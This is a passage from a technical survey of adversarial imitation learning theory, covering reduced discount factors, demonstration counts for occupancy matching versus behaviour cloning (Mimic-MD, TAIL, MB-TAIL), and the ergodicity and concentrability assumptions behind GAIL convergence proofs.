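$$\frac{2}{1-\hat\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma-\hat\gamma}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\hat\gamma\,\varepsilon_P}{1-\hat\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\hat\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_P$ is the error of the estimated transitions, added up over the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures in the estimated model, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the learner's average action error in that model. The first term is the error from training for a different objective. It equals twice the difference between the two effective horizons, so it grows as $\hat\gamma$ falls. The second term shrinks quickly as $\hat\gamma$ falls, and lowering $\hat\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the factor multiplying $\varepsilon_P$ from 19,800 to 180.

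The formula describes the trade-off but can't be used to choose $\hat\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\hat\gamma=0.9$, the first term alone is 180, although the value gap can never exceed 100. Evidence that such a low discount can help has to come from experiments. In small random MDPs with a single expert trajectory, a reduced discount gave the best results when supplementary data were scarce, and larger discounts did better as the data increased. On four simulated robots with one expert trajectory and 120 supplementary ones, the best discount was below 0.99 for all except HalfCheetah, though each result used only three random seeds.

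Lowering $\gamma$ in two existing offline methods, DemoDICE and SMODICE, made them steadily worse on a hopping robot. Ahn and colleagues trace this to the discriminator, which gives every recorded state-action pair the same weight, while the discounted occupancy measure weights a pair at step $t$ in proportion to $\gamma^t$. The learner therefore tries to match a distribution that may not be the occupancy measure of any policy. In a three-state example, the expert takes one of two actions with probability 0.6, and all recordings stop after three decisions. Matching the unweighted data recovers this probability only if $\gamma=0.5$.

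Weighting the recordings by $\gamma^t$ would correct the mismatch but waste most of the later data. Ahn and colleagues instead start some training runs from later points in the recordings, chosen so that the expert's discounted occupancy becomes roughly uniform over time steps and matches the unweighted data. This works because a policy that matches the expert's occupancy from the new starting states still has to choose the expert's actions wherever the expert goes. Drawing these starting states only from the single expert trajectory gave poor results because the learner got little practice outside it. Drawing them from all the recordings made performance on HalfCheetah robust across discount factors from 0.6 to 0.99.

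## How many expert demonstrations does matching need?

The number of demonstrations an adversarial imitator needs depends on how well it can estimate the expert's occupancy measure $\mu_E$ from them. Counting the expert's visits is not the best way to compute this estimate, $\hat\mu_E$.

### Counting the expert's visits

If a demonstration is stopped at random, its last state-action pair is an independent draw from $\mu_E$. If feature vectors and reward weights both have length at most 1, $4/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ such draws are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$.

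Weights of length 1 are a strong restriction, though. In the tabular case there is one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere, so the weights are the rewards themselves. A list of $d$ rewards between 0 and 1 is a vector of length up to $\sqrt d$. Allowing weights of that length multiplies the error by $\sqrt d$, and the count becomes

$$n=\frac{4d}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

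The derivation uses the expert only as a source of independent draws. The expert may therefore randomise or base its actions on past states and actions, and its policy need not belong to any class the learner knows.

Instead of keeping one pair per trajectory, the learner could use the discounted average of the features along the whole trajectory, which is the last pair's feature vector averaged over all possible stopping times. Averaging can't increase the variance, but it may not reduce it either, so demonstrations are counted in trajectories rather than steps. For example, if a car never leaves the crossing where it started, 461 recorded steps contain no more information about where the expert spends its time than one step does.

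In the tabular case, a direct calculation shows how the number of states affects the error. Let $K$ be the number of state-action pairs the expert ever visits. The recorded frequency of a pair with probability $\mu$ has an expected error of at most $\sqrt{\mu/n}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected errors sum to at most $\sqrt{K/n}$, so the expected total variation distance between $\hat\mu_E$ and $\mu_E$ is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{K/n}$.

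Suppose the learner returns the policy whose occupancy measure is nearest to $\hat\mu_E$. The expert's own occupancy measure is one of the candidates, so the learner's is at least as close to $\hat\mu_E$ as the expert's. The triangle inequality then bounds the expected distance between learner and expert by $\sqrt{K/n}$, and

$$n=\frac{K}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories bring the expected value gap down to $\varepsilon$. A deterministic expert takes one action per state, so $K\le S$, the number of states. An expert that randomises can have $K=SA$.

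For a town with 1,000 crossings, a deterministic expert, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, this gives 100,000 trajectories. If the expert visits all crossings equally often, each appears about 100 times in the sample, give or take 10. Each frequency is off by roughly 10%, and the learner has to allow for a reward under which all these errors add up. If the reward depends only on which of 64 regions the car is in, the same argument applies with $K=64$ and gives 6,400 trajectories.

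In a finite-horizon problem, the horizon $H$ replaces the effective horizon. In *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, Xu, Li and colleagues give a requirement of order $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for a deterministic expert, up to logarithmic factors, and note that this is tight in the worst case for an estimator that only counts visits.

### What counting misses

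If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state is enough to learn its action there. A learner that matches frequencies may not use this information. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. Each episode lasts one step and starts in one of two states with equal probability, and only the expert's action earns a reward of 1. Of ten recorded episodes, four start in the first state and six in the second.

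A learner that always copies the expert has frequencies of 0.5 and 0.5 in the two states, while the recording has 0.4 and 0.6, a total absolute difference of 0.2. If the learner takes the wrong action on one in five visits to the first state, its frequencies are 0.4 for the right action there, 0.1 for the wrong action, and 0.5 for the second state. The difference is again 0.2. Matching therefore scores the two policies equally, even though the second has a value gap of 0.1 and the recordings show what the expert does in both states.

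Behaviour cloning can only go wrong in states that are missing from the data, and Rajaraman and colleagues calculated how often that happens. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step $t$ with probability $p$. All $n$ trajectories miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected chance of meeting an unseen state. This product is less than $0.37/n$ for every $p$, because common states are almost certainly in the data and rare ones add little to the chance. Over $S$ states, the chance is at most $0.37S/n$ at each step. The learner can go wrong at any of $H$ steps, and each error lowers the value by at most $H$, so the expected value gap is at most $0.37SH^2/n$. Cloning therefore needs about $SH^2/\varepsilon$ trajectories, compared with $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ for counting visits.

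Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on this rate without knowing the dynamics. In their worst case, the expert's action moves the agent to a state drawn from $\nu_0$, and any other action traps it in a bad state. Nearly all the states have probability $1/(n+1)$ under $\nu_0$, so each has a substantial chance of being absent from the data at a given step. The probability that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is of order $St/n$, and summing this over the episode gives $SH^2/n$.

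Asking the expert for advice during $n$ episodes doesn't help in this MDP, because a learner that departs from the advice ends up in the bad state, where it can learn nothing more. DAgger therefore can't do better than cloning in the worst case. An older example by Ross and Bagnell is weaker evidence for the quadratic performance loss. It shows that a policy with a given error rate can lose that much, but cloning would solve their problem perfectly after one demonstration.

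### Simulating what is already known

A learner that knows the transition law can do better than either method. Mimic-MD, from the same paper by Rajaraman and colleagues, combines copying with matching:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves, and copy the expert's action wherever the first half shows it.
2. For trajectories that have stayed within these known states, compute the probability under the expert exactly. All the actions are known, so it is the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities.
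3. For trajectories that have left the known states at some point, count visits in the second half.
4. Among the policies that copy the known actions, choose the one whose occupancy best matches the result.

The split is necessary because the first half determines which states are known. Its trajectories visit only those states, so counting in the first half would give zero for the unknown part.

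The gain comes from using counts only for the few trajectories that leave the known states. By step $t$, the expert has left these states with probability at most about $St/n$. If visits with total probability $m$ are spread over $S$ pairs, estimating them by counting gives an error of order $\sqrt{Sm/n}$. With $m=St/n$, this error is $S\sqrt t/n$, and summing over $H$ steps gives $SH^{3/2}/n$. The table shows the resulting numbers of trajectories for 1,000 states and $H=100$, without constants or logarithms.

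| Value gap | Counting visits, $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Cloning, $SH^2/\varepsilon$ | Mimic-MD, $SH^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The power $H^{3/2}$ is the best possible for time-dependent policies. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, using an MDP with one important decision. At each step the agent has a chance of about $1/n$ of reaching a fork, where one branch earns 1 at every later step and the other earns nothing. The expert's choice at the fork may differ at every time step, and a constant fraction of these choices does not appear in the data. The unknown choices partly cancel, as coin flips do, so the uncertainty about the reward at step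 $t$ is of order $\sqrt t/n$, which adds up to order $H^{3/2}/n$ over the whole episode. This lower bound holds with three states and has no factor of $S$, while the earlier one for known dynamics is of order $SH/n$, so neither shows that the full product $SH^{3/2}$ is necessary.

Knowing that the expert is optimal for the true reward helps. In the fork example, a different algorithm then achieves a gap of order $H/n$, up to logarithms. An optimal expert wouldn't choose the branch that earns nothing, so this assumption removes most of the example's uncertainty. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, however, assuming an optimal expert makes no difference in the worst case.

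### TAIL and MB-TAIL

Mimic-MD was hard to run. It originally optimised a polynomial of degree $H$ in the action probabilities. The 2021 paper turned this into a convex program solvable in polynomial time, but its memory use grows with $S^2A^2H^2$. *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) reports that Mimic-MD ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes once $H$ reached 100.

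Their algorithm TAIL keeps the estimator but no longer requires the final policy to copy the known actions. It can then use the ordinary adversarial game, with a full policy optimisation in every round. Memory use falls to the order of $SAH$, and the number of demonstrations stays at $SH^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors.

In a test where every state was absorbing, the value gap of the older matching methods fell like $1/\sqrt n$, the rate expected when the occupancy measure is estimated by counting. The gaps of TAIL and cloning fell much faster. On the reset problem behind Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, the gap fell roughly like $1/n$ for all the methods. The two worst cases are different problems, so comparing how many demonstrations each method needs in its worst case doesn't show which is better on a given task.

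If the learner doesn't know the transition law, it can't compute the probability of a known trajectory, but it can estimate that probability by sampling. MB-TAIL clones a policy from the first half of the demonstrations, runs it in the environment, and counts visits only along trajectories that have stayed within the known states. The clone takes the same actions as the expert in those states, so these trajectories are as likely as they would be under the expert. Running the clone replaces demonstrations the expert would otherwise have to give.

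MB-TAIL also needs a transition model to work out where candidate policies would lead. It gets one by exploring before it imitates, with a method whose model predicts the return of every policy accurately under every reward. For $\varepsilon<1$, Xu and colleagues prove that the following numbers are enough, up to logarithms:

$$\text{demonstrations: } \frac{SH^{3/2}}{\varepsilon},\qquad \text{episodes: } \frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

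MB-TAIL needs fewer demonstrations and fewer episodes than OAL, which needs $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. MB-TAIL uses only $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ of its episodes to run the cloned policy and the rest to learn the model.

When there are many states, all these figures are too large to be practical. Xu and colleagues replace $S$ with a smaller number of groups of states, but someone has to give the learner a grouping in which states in the same group have equal rewards, equal probabilities of moving to each group, and the same expert action.

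### Learning from a single trajectory

Matching often works with far fewer demonstrations than these formulas suggest. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Xu and colleagues gave two learners a single trajectory of 1,000 steps. The learner that used behavioural cloning had a return 2,543 points below the expert's, while the one that minimised total variation distance was only 33 points below.

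To explain this, they studied MDPs with good states and inescapable bad ones. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and can lead to any good state. Every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. A robot that falls over and can't get up is roughly in this position. For a learner that knows the dynamics and matches the recorded frequencies at every step, they prove an expected value gap of order

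$$\min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{S/n}\Big\},$$

which doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

This is because the expert's earlier actions can be inferred from later steps. Suppose there are two good states, two steps, and two demonstrations. Both demonstrations start in the first state and one moves to the second, so neither includes the expert's action in the second state at step 1. A cloner has to guess that action. It starts in the second state half the time and guesses wrong in half of those cases, so its value gap is $0.25\times2=0.5$.

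A matching learner can try actions and see where they lead. Let $\beta$ be the probability that it takes the expert's action in the unseen state. At step 1, the mismatch is 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. But a wrong action leads to the bad state at step 2, where the expert never goes, so the total mismatch is $2-\beta$. The learner minimises this by choosing $\beta=1$, which makes its value gap zero. Xu and colleagues extend this argument backwards through the whole episode. Only the last step can add to the value gap, because it has no later step to correct it.

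In a test with 20 states, one demonstration and 1,000 steps, the matching learner had a value gap of 0.71, while cloning had a gap of 999 out of a possible 1,000. The summed absolute error in the estimated frequencies was 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. The usual proof bounds the gap by that error, so its bound would have been too loose to be useful here.

The number of demonstrations that matching needs depends heavily on the structure of the problem. If all states are absorbing, a wrong action doesn't change which states are visited later, so later states can't reveal the mistake. Matching then has a worst-case gap of order $H\sqrt{S/n}$ once $n$ exceeds the number of states $S$, the same as the general bound.

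### From fixed episodes to discounting

The first demonstration count in this section, with $d$ features, applies directly to discounted problems, but Mimic-MD, TAIL and the single-trajectory analysis all assume episodes of fixed length. Rajaraman and colleagues believe that their analysis would give similar results with discounting, but do not prove it.

The proof of the upper bound changes little. The error $S\sqrt t/n$ at step $t$ now has weight $\gamma^t$. The sum of $\gamma^t\sqrt t$ over all steps is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$, so about $S/((1-\gamma)^{3/2}\varepsilon)$ trajectories are enough, if each is long enough that the steps after it ends have negligible total weight. The learner obtains a policy that uses a different rule at every step, but it knows the dynamics, so it can convert this policy into a stationary one with the same occupancy measure.

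The lower bound does not transfer in the same way. It relies on an expert who makes unrelated choices at the fork at different times. The $n$ demonstrations reach the fork about $H$ times in total, and a stationary expert would reveal its choice on the first visit. The single-trajectory proof is also hard to transfer because it works backwards from the last step, and a discounted problem has no last step. MB-TAIL's guarantee depends on an exploration theorem for fixed-length episodes, and the MB-TAIL paper gives no discounted version.

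Whether cloning's value gap still grows quadratically with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, depends on how the data are counted. Xu and colleagues report that the limits on cloning are similar in discounted problems. With $n$ independent state-action pairs, the learner in the reset problem errs with probability of order $S/n$ at each step and loses up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in value per error, so the value gap is of order $S/((1-\gamma)^2n)$. But in that problem, a long trajectory from a stationary expert visits about $1/(1-\gamma)$ different states, and each observation is useful at every time step. The gap therefore has one less factor of the effective horizon when $n$ is the number of trajectories.

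### Cloning without the horizon penalty

Foster and colleagues prove a general form of this for maximum-likelihood cloning, which minimises the logarithmic loss $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. With a deterministic expert in $\Pi$ and a total reward of at most $R$ per episode, the value gap after $n$ trajectories is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The result follows from applying the elimination argument for single pairs to whole trajectories. For an expert trajectory $\tau$, let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ would repeat all of the expert's actions. When $\pi$ does so, it earns the same reward as the expert. Its value gap is therefore at most $R\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average of $1-q(\tau)$ over the expert's trajectories.

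The expert's policy gives every recorded action probability 1, so the maximum-likelihood policy must do so too. A policy with a given $\rho$ gives every action probability 1 on at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of expert trajectories. The rest of the calculation is the same as for single pairs, so with probability $1-\delta$, no policy with $\rho>\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ gives every recorded action probability 1.

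This is consistent with the lower bound of order $SH^2/n$. In a tabular problem, the class of policies with a separate rule for each of the $H$ steps has $\ln|\Pi|=SH\ln A$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, then $R=H$, and the formula gives $SH^2\ln A/n$. One factor of $H$ comes from the size of the reward and the other from learning a new rule for every step. If a single rule or neural network is used for all steps, $\ln|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$, and the second factor disappears.

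The remaining factor of $R$ is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues show that with $R=H$, any learner can lose on the order of $H/n$, even if it has only two policies to choose between and can query the expert online. For example, suppose one episode in $n$ starts in a special state, where the episode earns $R$ if the learner takes the expert's action and nothing otherwise. With probability about 37%, none of the $n$ demonstrations includes this state. The learner then has to guess, so its expected loss is about $0.18R/n$.

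The argument also works with discounting. If every demonstration lasts $T$ steps and one stationary policy class serves all of them, the value gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\gamma^T\right).$$

Recording 187 trajectories of 461 steps each is enough for a million policies, $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$. The earlier bound for the same problem requires about 17,000 independent pairs, each from a separate trajectory.

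Let $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ be the value gap as a fraction of the largest possible return. Matching by counting needs $K/\alpha^2$ trajectories, and cloning a deterministic expert needs about $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/\alpha$. Neither formula contains the horizon. The textbook comparison, in which the cloning count contains $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, makes cloning look much worse than it has to be.

### Experts who randomise

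Much of this advantage depends on the expert being deterministic. If the expert randomises, one visit to a state no longer reveals how it behaves there, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee weakens in the worst case to order $R\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. They prove that this $1/\sqrt n$ rate is unavoidable, though the bound is smaller when returns vary little.

Rajaraman and colleagues seem to say the opposite. They analyse a cloner that copies the recorded action frequencies in every state that appears in the demonstrations and acts at random in the others. Its expected value gap is of order $SH^2\ln n/n$ for any expert, including one that randomises, and does not depend on the number of actions.

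Rajaraman and colleagues bound the value gap averaged over possible datasets, while Foster and colleagues bound the gap on nearly every dataset. Suppose the expert flips a fair coin between two actions, one of which earns 1. After 100 recordings, the cloner chooses that action with probability 0.5, give or take 0.05. Its average value gap is zero, since it is as likely to do better than the expert as worse. On a typical dataset, however, the gap is about 0.05 in one direction or the other, and it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. Someone who has collected one dataset and wants to deploy one policy needs the kind of guarantee that Foster and colleagues give.

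Mimic-MD also loses its advantage when the expert randomises, because it relies on copying known actions exactly. For such an expert, Rajaraman and colleagues have no better bound with known dynamics than the one for behaviour cloning.

### Policy classes and reward classes

For a randomising expert, cloning and matching both need a number of trajectories proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. This is multiplied by the logarithm of the number of policies for cloning, and by the number of reward features for matching. In the town with 1,000 crossings, four directions and a reward that depends on 64 regions, these factors are about 1,386 and 64. Matching requires estimating less than cloning does when a driver's behaviour is complicated but its purpose is simple.

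With a deterministic expert, the method that needs fewer trajectories depends on the target accuracy $\varepsilon$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, the formulas give 6,400 trajectories for matching and about 14,000 for cloning. At $\varepsilon=1$, they give 640,000 for matching and 139,000 for cloning. Cloning needs fewer trajectories below $\varepsilon\approx4.6$ because its count grows only like $1/\varepsilon$.

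These figures assume that the reward class used for matching contains the true reward, or comes close, and that the policy class used for cloning contains the expert. A small violation of the second assumption, expert realizability, can restore the horizon penalty. Suppose a car meets two kinds of crossing, and every policy in the class turns left with the same probability $\theta$ at both. While the car is on the road, each crossing is of the rare kind with probability 0.01. The expert turns left at rare crossings and goes straight at common ones, and it earns 1 at every step. Going straight at a rare crossing loses only that step's reward, but turning left at a common one puts the car in a ditch forever.

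With $\gamma=0.99$ the expert's return is 100. The best policy in the class never turns left ($\theta=0$), and its return is 99. The cloner can't choose it, because it gives probability zero to the left turns in the recordings. The logarithmic loss is lowest at $\theta=0.01$, the overall share of left turns. The cloned car soon turns left at a common crossing, and its return is 49.5, which more demonstrations don't improve.

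The occupancy measure of the policy that never turns left differs from the expert's by 0.01 in total variation distance. A learner that returns the nearest policy in the class therefore has a value gap of at most 1 once it has enough data. In general, if the best policy in the class is at distance $a$ from the expert, matching returns a policy at distance at most $a$ plus twice the estimation error, and the value gap is at most this bound times the effective horizon. To find the nearest policy, though, the learner has to discover that left turns end in the ditch, which no demonstration shows.

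## Why did early convergence proofs assume ergodicity or coverage?

The policy player's own trajectories may seldom reach the states where it most needs accurate action values, which makes it hard to prove that its regret is small. Consecutive state-action pairs also depend on each other, so an average over a trajectory can be a poor estimate. Several proofs published between 2019 and 2023 assume ergodicity to handle this dependence. They assume either coverage or accurate action values to handle the rarely visited states.

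### What ergodicity is for

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, assume that the starting state soon stops mattering, whatever the policy. Formally, there are constants $C_M>0$ and $\rho<1$ such that for every policy $\pi$, starting state $s$ and step $t$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\Pr(s_t=\cdot\mid s_0=s),\,\chi_\pi\big)\le C_M\,\rho^t,$$

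where $\chi_\pi$ is the policy's long-run state distribution.

This lets the learner estimate gradients from one long trajectory. The correlation between states $k$ steps apart is of order $\rho^k$, and these correlations sum to about $1/(1-\rho)$, so $B$ consecutive state-action pairs give roughly as much information as $B(1-\rho)$ independent ones. When the policy changes, the trajectory continues from the last state reached under the old policy, but the effect of that starting state fades at the same rate.

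Ergodicity also makes the occupancy measure vary smoothly with the policy. A gradient step is reliable only if the gradient changes little along the way. If $\theta$ lists the action probabilities in all states, Guan and colleagues use the bound

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_\theta,\mu_{\theta'})\le\frac{\sqrt A}{2}\left(1+\big\lceil\log_\rho C_M^{-1}\big\rceil+\frac{1}{1-\rho}\right)\|\theta-\theta'\|_2 .$$

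With slow mixing, a small change in the policy can change the occupancy measure a lot, so the steps have to be small.

Their algorithms follow GAIL's loop, but in each round they nearly maximise the objective over rewards before taking a single policy step. The reward may depend nonlinearly on its parameters, as long as a regulariser $\psi$ makes the objective strongly concave in those parameters, which guarantees a single maximum that gradient steps find quickly. The table shows the rates for different policy steps, omitting constants and logarithms.

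| Policy step | Error after $T$ rounds | Samples for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T)$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Frank–Wolfe | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T)$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Natural gradient | $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| TRPO | $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| TRPO with entropy bonus | $1/((1-\gamma)^3T)$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

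Projected gradient moves the action probabilities along the gradient and then back to the nearest valid distribution. Frank–Wolfe moves them part of the way towards the actions with the best gradient values. Natural gradient also works for neural-network policies, but leaves an error that depends on how well the network can represent the required update. The form of the TRPO step analysed here is the same exponential rule that OAL uses. Its rate depends on $\gamma$ and $T$ in the same way as the regret bound for that rule with exact action values.

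The entropy bonus gives the best rate partly because it changes the problem. A bonus of weight $\lambda$ can shift the best achievable return by up to $\lambda\ln A/(1-\gamma)$, so $\lambda$ must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$ to solve the original problem. With the theorem's step sizes of $1/(\lambda(t+2))$, the error normally scales like $1/(\lambda T)$, so the number of rounds returns to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and the number of samples to $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The reward regulariser also weakens the guarantee, because the value gap under the worst reward can exceed $\varepsilon$ by up to the maximum of $\psi$.

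### Restarts make every chain ergodic

Guan and colleagues incorrectly remark that their assumption holds for every time-homogeneous Markov chain with finitely many states. A car that switches between two crossings at every step is a counterexample. In the long run it spends half its time at each crossing, but at any given step it is certainly at one of them, so the total variation distance between its distribution at that step and its long-run distribution is always one half.

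Absorbing states cause a different failure. In the earlier example of the car that can slip into a ditch, the expert never slips, so the car stays wherever it starts and there is no single long-run distribution. If a learner slips with probability $p>0$, its long-run distribution puts all its weight on the ditch. After $t$ steps, a car that started on the road is still at distance $(1-p)^t$ from that distribution, so no single $\rho<1$ works for every $p$. For a car that starts on the road, the long-run distribution also jumps from the road to the ditch as soon as $p$ becomes positive, so it isn't a smooth function of the policy.

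Both problems disappear if the learner restarts from $\nu_0$ with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. If $p$ is the current state distribution, the next one is

$$\tilde P_\pi\,p=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0+\gamma P_\pi\,p .$$

For two starting distributions $p$ and $q$, the restart terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\tilde P_\pi p,\tilde P_\pi q)=\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P_\pi p,P_\pi q)\le\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

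By the flow equation, the state occupancy $\nu_\pi$ is a fixed point of $\tilde P_\pi$. Setting $q=\nu_\pi$ and repeating the step $t$ times therefore bounds the distance to $\nu_\pi$ by $\gamma^t$. This makes the restarted chain ergodic with $C_M=1$ and $\rho=\gamma$, for every policy in every discounted MDP. The same bound follows from running two copies of the chain that restart at the same times and from the same state. They can follow the same path after their first restart, and the probability of no restart in $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$.

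Guan and colleagues allow either chain in their assumption, and their algorithms sample from the restarted one, so their ergodicity assumption rules out no MDPs. But they treat $\rho$ as a constant in their rates, which hides a dependence on the horizon. Setting $\rho=\gamma$ turns each factor of $1/(1-\rho)$ into an effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, 10,000 consecutive pairs are about as informative as 100 independent ones. A learner would also get about 100 independent pairs by keeping only the last pair of each episode.

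Smoothness doesn't need ergodicity either. The flow equation bounds the total variation distance between any two occupancy measures by the average action error divided by $1-\gamma$. In terms of $\theta$, this gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_\theta,\mu_{\theta'})\le\frac{\sqrt A}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2,$$

slightly better than the ergodic bound with $\rho=\gamma$.

### Where ergodicity does real work

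A learner that optimizes the undiscounted average reward can't use restarts in this way, because they would change its objective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study GAIL in this setting and assume that the expert's state-action pairs form a stationary process in which dependence decays exponentially.

Under this assumption, a longer demonstration contains more information. The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks and treats the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Two odd blocks have an even block between them, which makes them nearly independent. With $n$ trajectories of $T$ steps, the effective sample size is $nT/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a power of $\ln T$ with constants that depend on the mixing rate. If the reward is a bounded combination of $q$ features, the learner's distance from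 the expert exceeds the smallest achievable distance by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{q\,\zeta}{nT}},$$

up to logarithms and the optimisation error. For a neural-network reward with $D$ layers of width $d$, $d^2D$ replaces $q$. Without mixing, the same expression could be far too optimistic, as it would be for a car that never leaves its first crossing.

Their result on training also assumes that every policy mixes at a common geometric rate, and that the long-run distribution and action values vary smoothly with the policy parameters. With a linear reward and alternating gradient steps, about $1/\varepsilon$ updates, each using a batch of about $1/\varepsilon$ samples, bring the squared gradient below $\varepsilon$. This proves that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, though the policy there may still be bad.

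### An ergodic chain can miss the states that matter

Consider a road with crossings numbered from 0 to 30. At each crossing, the correct action moves the car to the next crossing, or keeps it in place at crossing 30, and the other action returns it to crossing 0. The expert always acts correctly, while the learner starts by choosing between the two actions at random. Let $\gamma=0.99$.

The restarted chain mixes at rate 0.99 under every policy. The expert's state occupancy at crossing 30 is $0.99^{30}\approx0.74$. The learner gets there only after 30 correct choices in a row, so its occupancy is $0.74\times2^{-30}$, or about $7\times10^{-10}$. It would almost certainly learn nothing about this crossing from a million steps. Mixing ensures that the learner samples its own occupancy measure reliably, but that measure can put almost no weight on the states the expert visits most.

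Now suppose the environment itself sends the car back to the start with probability 0.01 at each step, and the only reward feature marks crossing 30. The expert's average reward is 0.74 and the learner's is nearly zero. Yet the gradient of the learner's average reward with respect to its action probabilities is below $10^{-7}$, because the probabilities of all the actions needed to reach the reward multiply. The learner is therefore almost at a stationary point, even though its policy is useless.

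Guan and colleagues go beyond stationary points by using gradient dominance. This property bounds the remaining value gap by a constant times the largest improvement that the gradient predicts. The performance-difference lemma shows where the constant comes from. For a fixed reward,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\left(\max_s\frac{\nu_E(s)}{\nu_\pi(s)}\right)\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\nu_\pi(s)\max_a\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

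The first bracket is a concentrability coefficient, and everything after it is the predicted improvement, which uses the learner's own weight for each state. On the road with 31 crossings, the coefficient equals $2^{30}$, about a billion. It does not appear explicitly in their rates for projected gradient and Frank–Wolfe. The coefficient is finite whenever $\nu_0$ gives positive probability to every state the expert visits, because restarts ensure that $\nu_\pi(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)$.

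The exponential rule avoids this coefficient because it updates every state fully, however rarely the learner visits it, but it needs action values in every state. Guan and colleagues estimate each value with a run of random length that starts at the chosen state-action pair, which requires a generative model. With 1,000 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, one run from every pair takes about 800,000 steps per round. The sample counts in the table don't include these steps.

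Imitation can succeed despite poor coverage. If the learner can assign each crossing its own reward, the reward that best separates the expert from the random learner is positive at every crossing from number 6 onwards. The random learner is at those crossings on about one step in 64, so it soon finds the reward. As it gets further along the road, the reward that best separates it from the expert shifts to later crossings. The demonstrations can therefore guide exploration, but a proof would have to show that they do, and a worst-case concentrability coefficient doesn't capture this effect.

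### Concentrability and neural networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, use concentrability to transfer the accuracy of a critic from one distribution to another. Here the critic is a network that estimates action values, unlike the critic in Wasserstein imitation, which supplies rewards. They fit it on the long-run distribution $q_k$ of state-action pairs under the current policy. The policy player needs it to be accurate on the expert's pairs. If $e_k(s,a)$ is the critic's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

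$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_E\,|e_k|=\sum_{s,a}q_k\,\frac{\mu_E}{q_k}\,|e_k|\le\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}q_k\Big(\frac{\mu_E}{q_k}\Big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}q_k\,e_k^2}.$$

The first square root is a concentrability coefficient and the second is the error that training reduces. Zhang and colleagues assume that a constant $C_h$ bounds such coefficients for both the occupancy measure and the long-run distribution of every policy the algorithm produces. Nobody can check this assumption before running the algorithm.

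Their algorithm starts from the uniform policy, so the bound must hold for that policy too. For the occupancy measures in the 31-crossing example, the coefficient is about 40,000. The batch size needed to control the sampling error grows at least with the square of the coefficient, which is a factor of 1.6 billion. In the slip example, the coefficient is infinite because the uniform policy's long-run distribution puts no weight on the road, where the expert spends all its time. Fitting the critic on the restarted chain would reduce the coefficient to about 10.

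The policy, the reward and the critic are two-layer networks with rectified linear units, and all three start from the same random weights. The weights must stay within a fixed distance of this starting point. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the transition law is linear in an infinite family of random-network features. In each round the algorithm fits the critic, takes a natural-gradient step on the policy and a gradient step on the reward. After $T$ rounds, the mixture of all the policies has an expected value gap, under the worst reward in the class, of order

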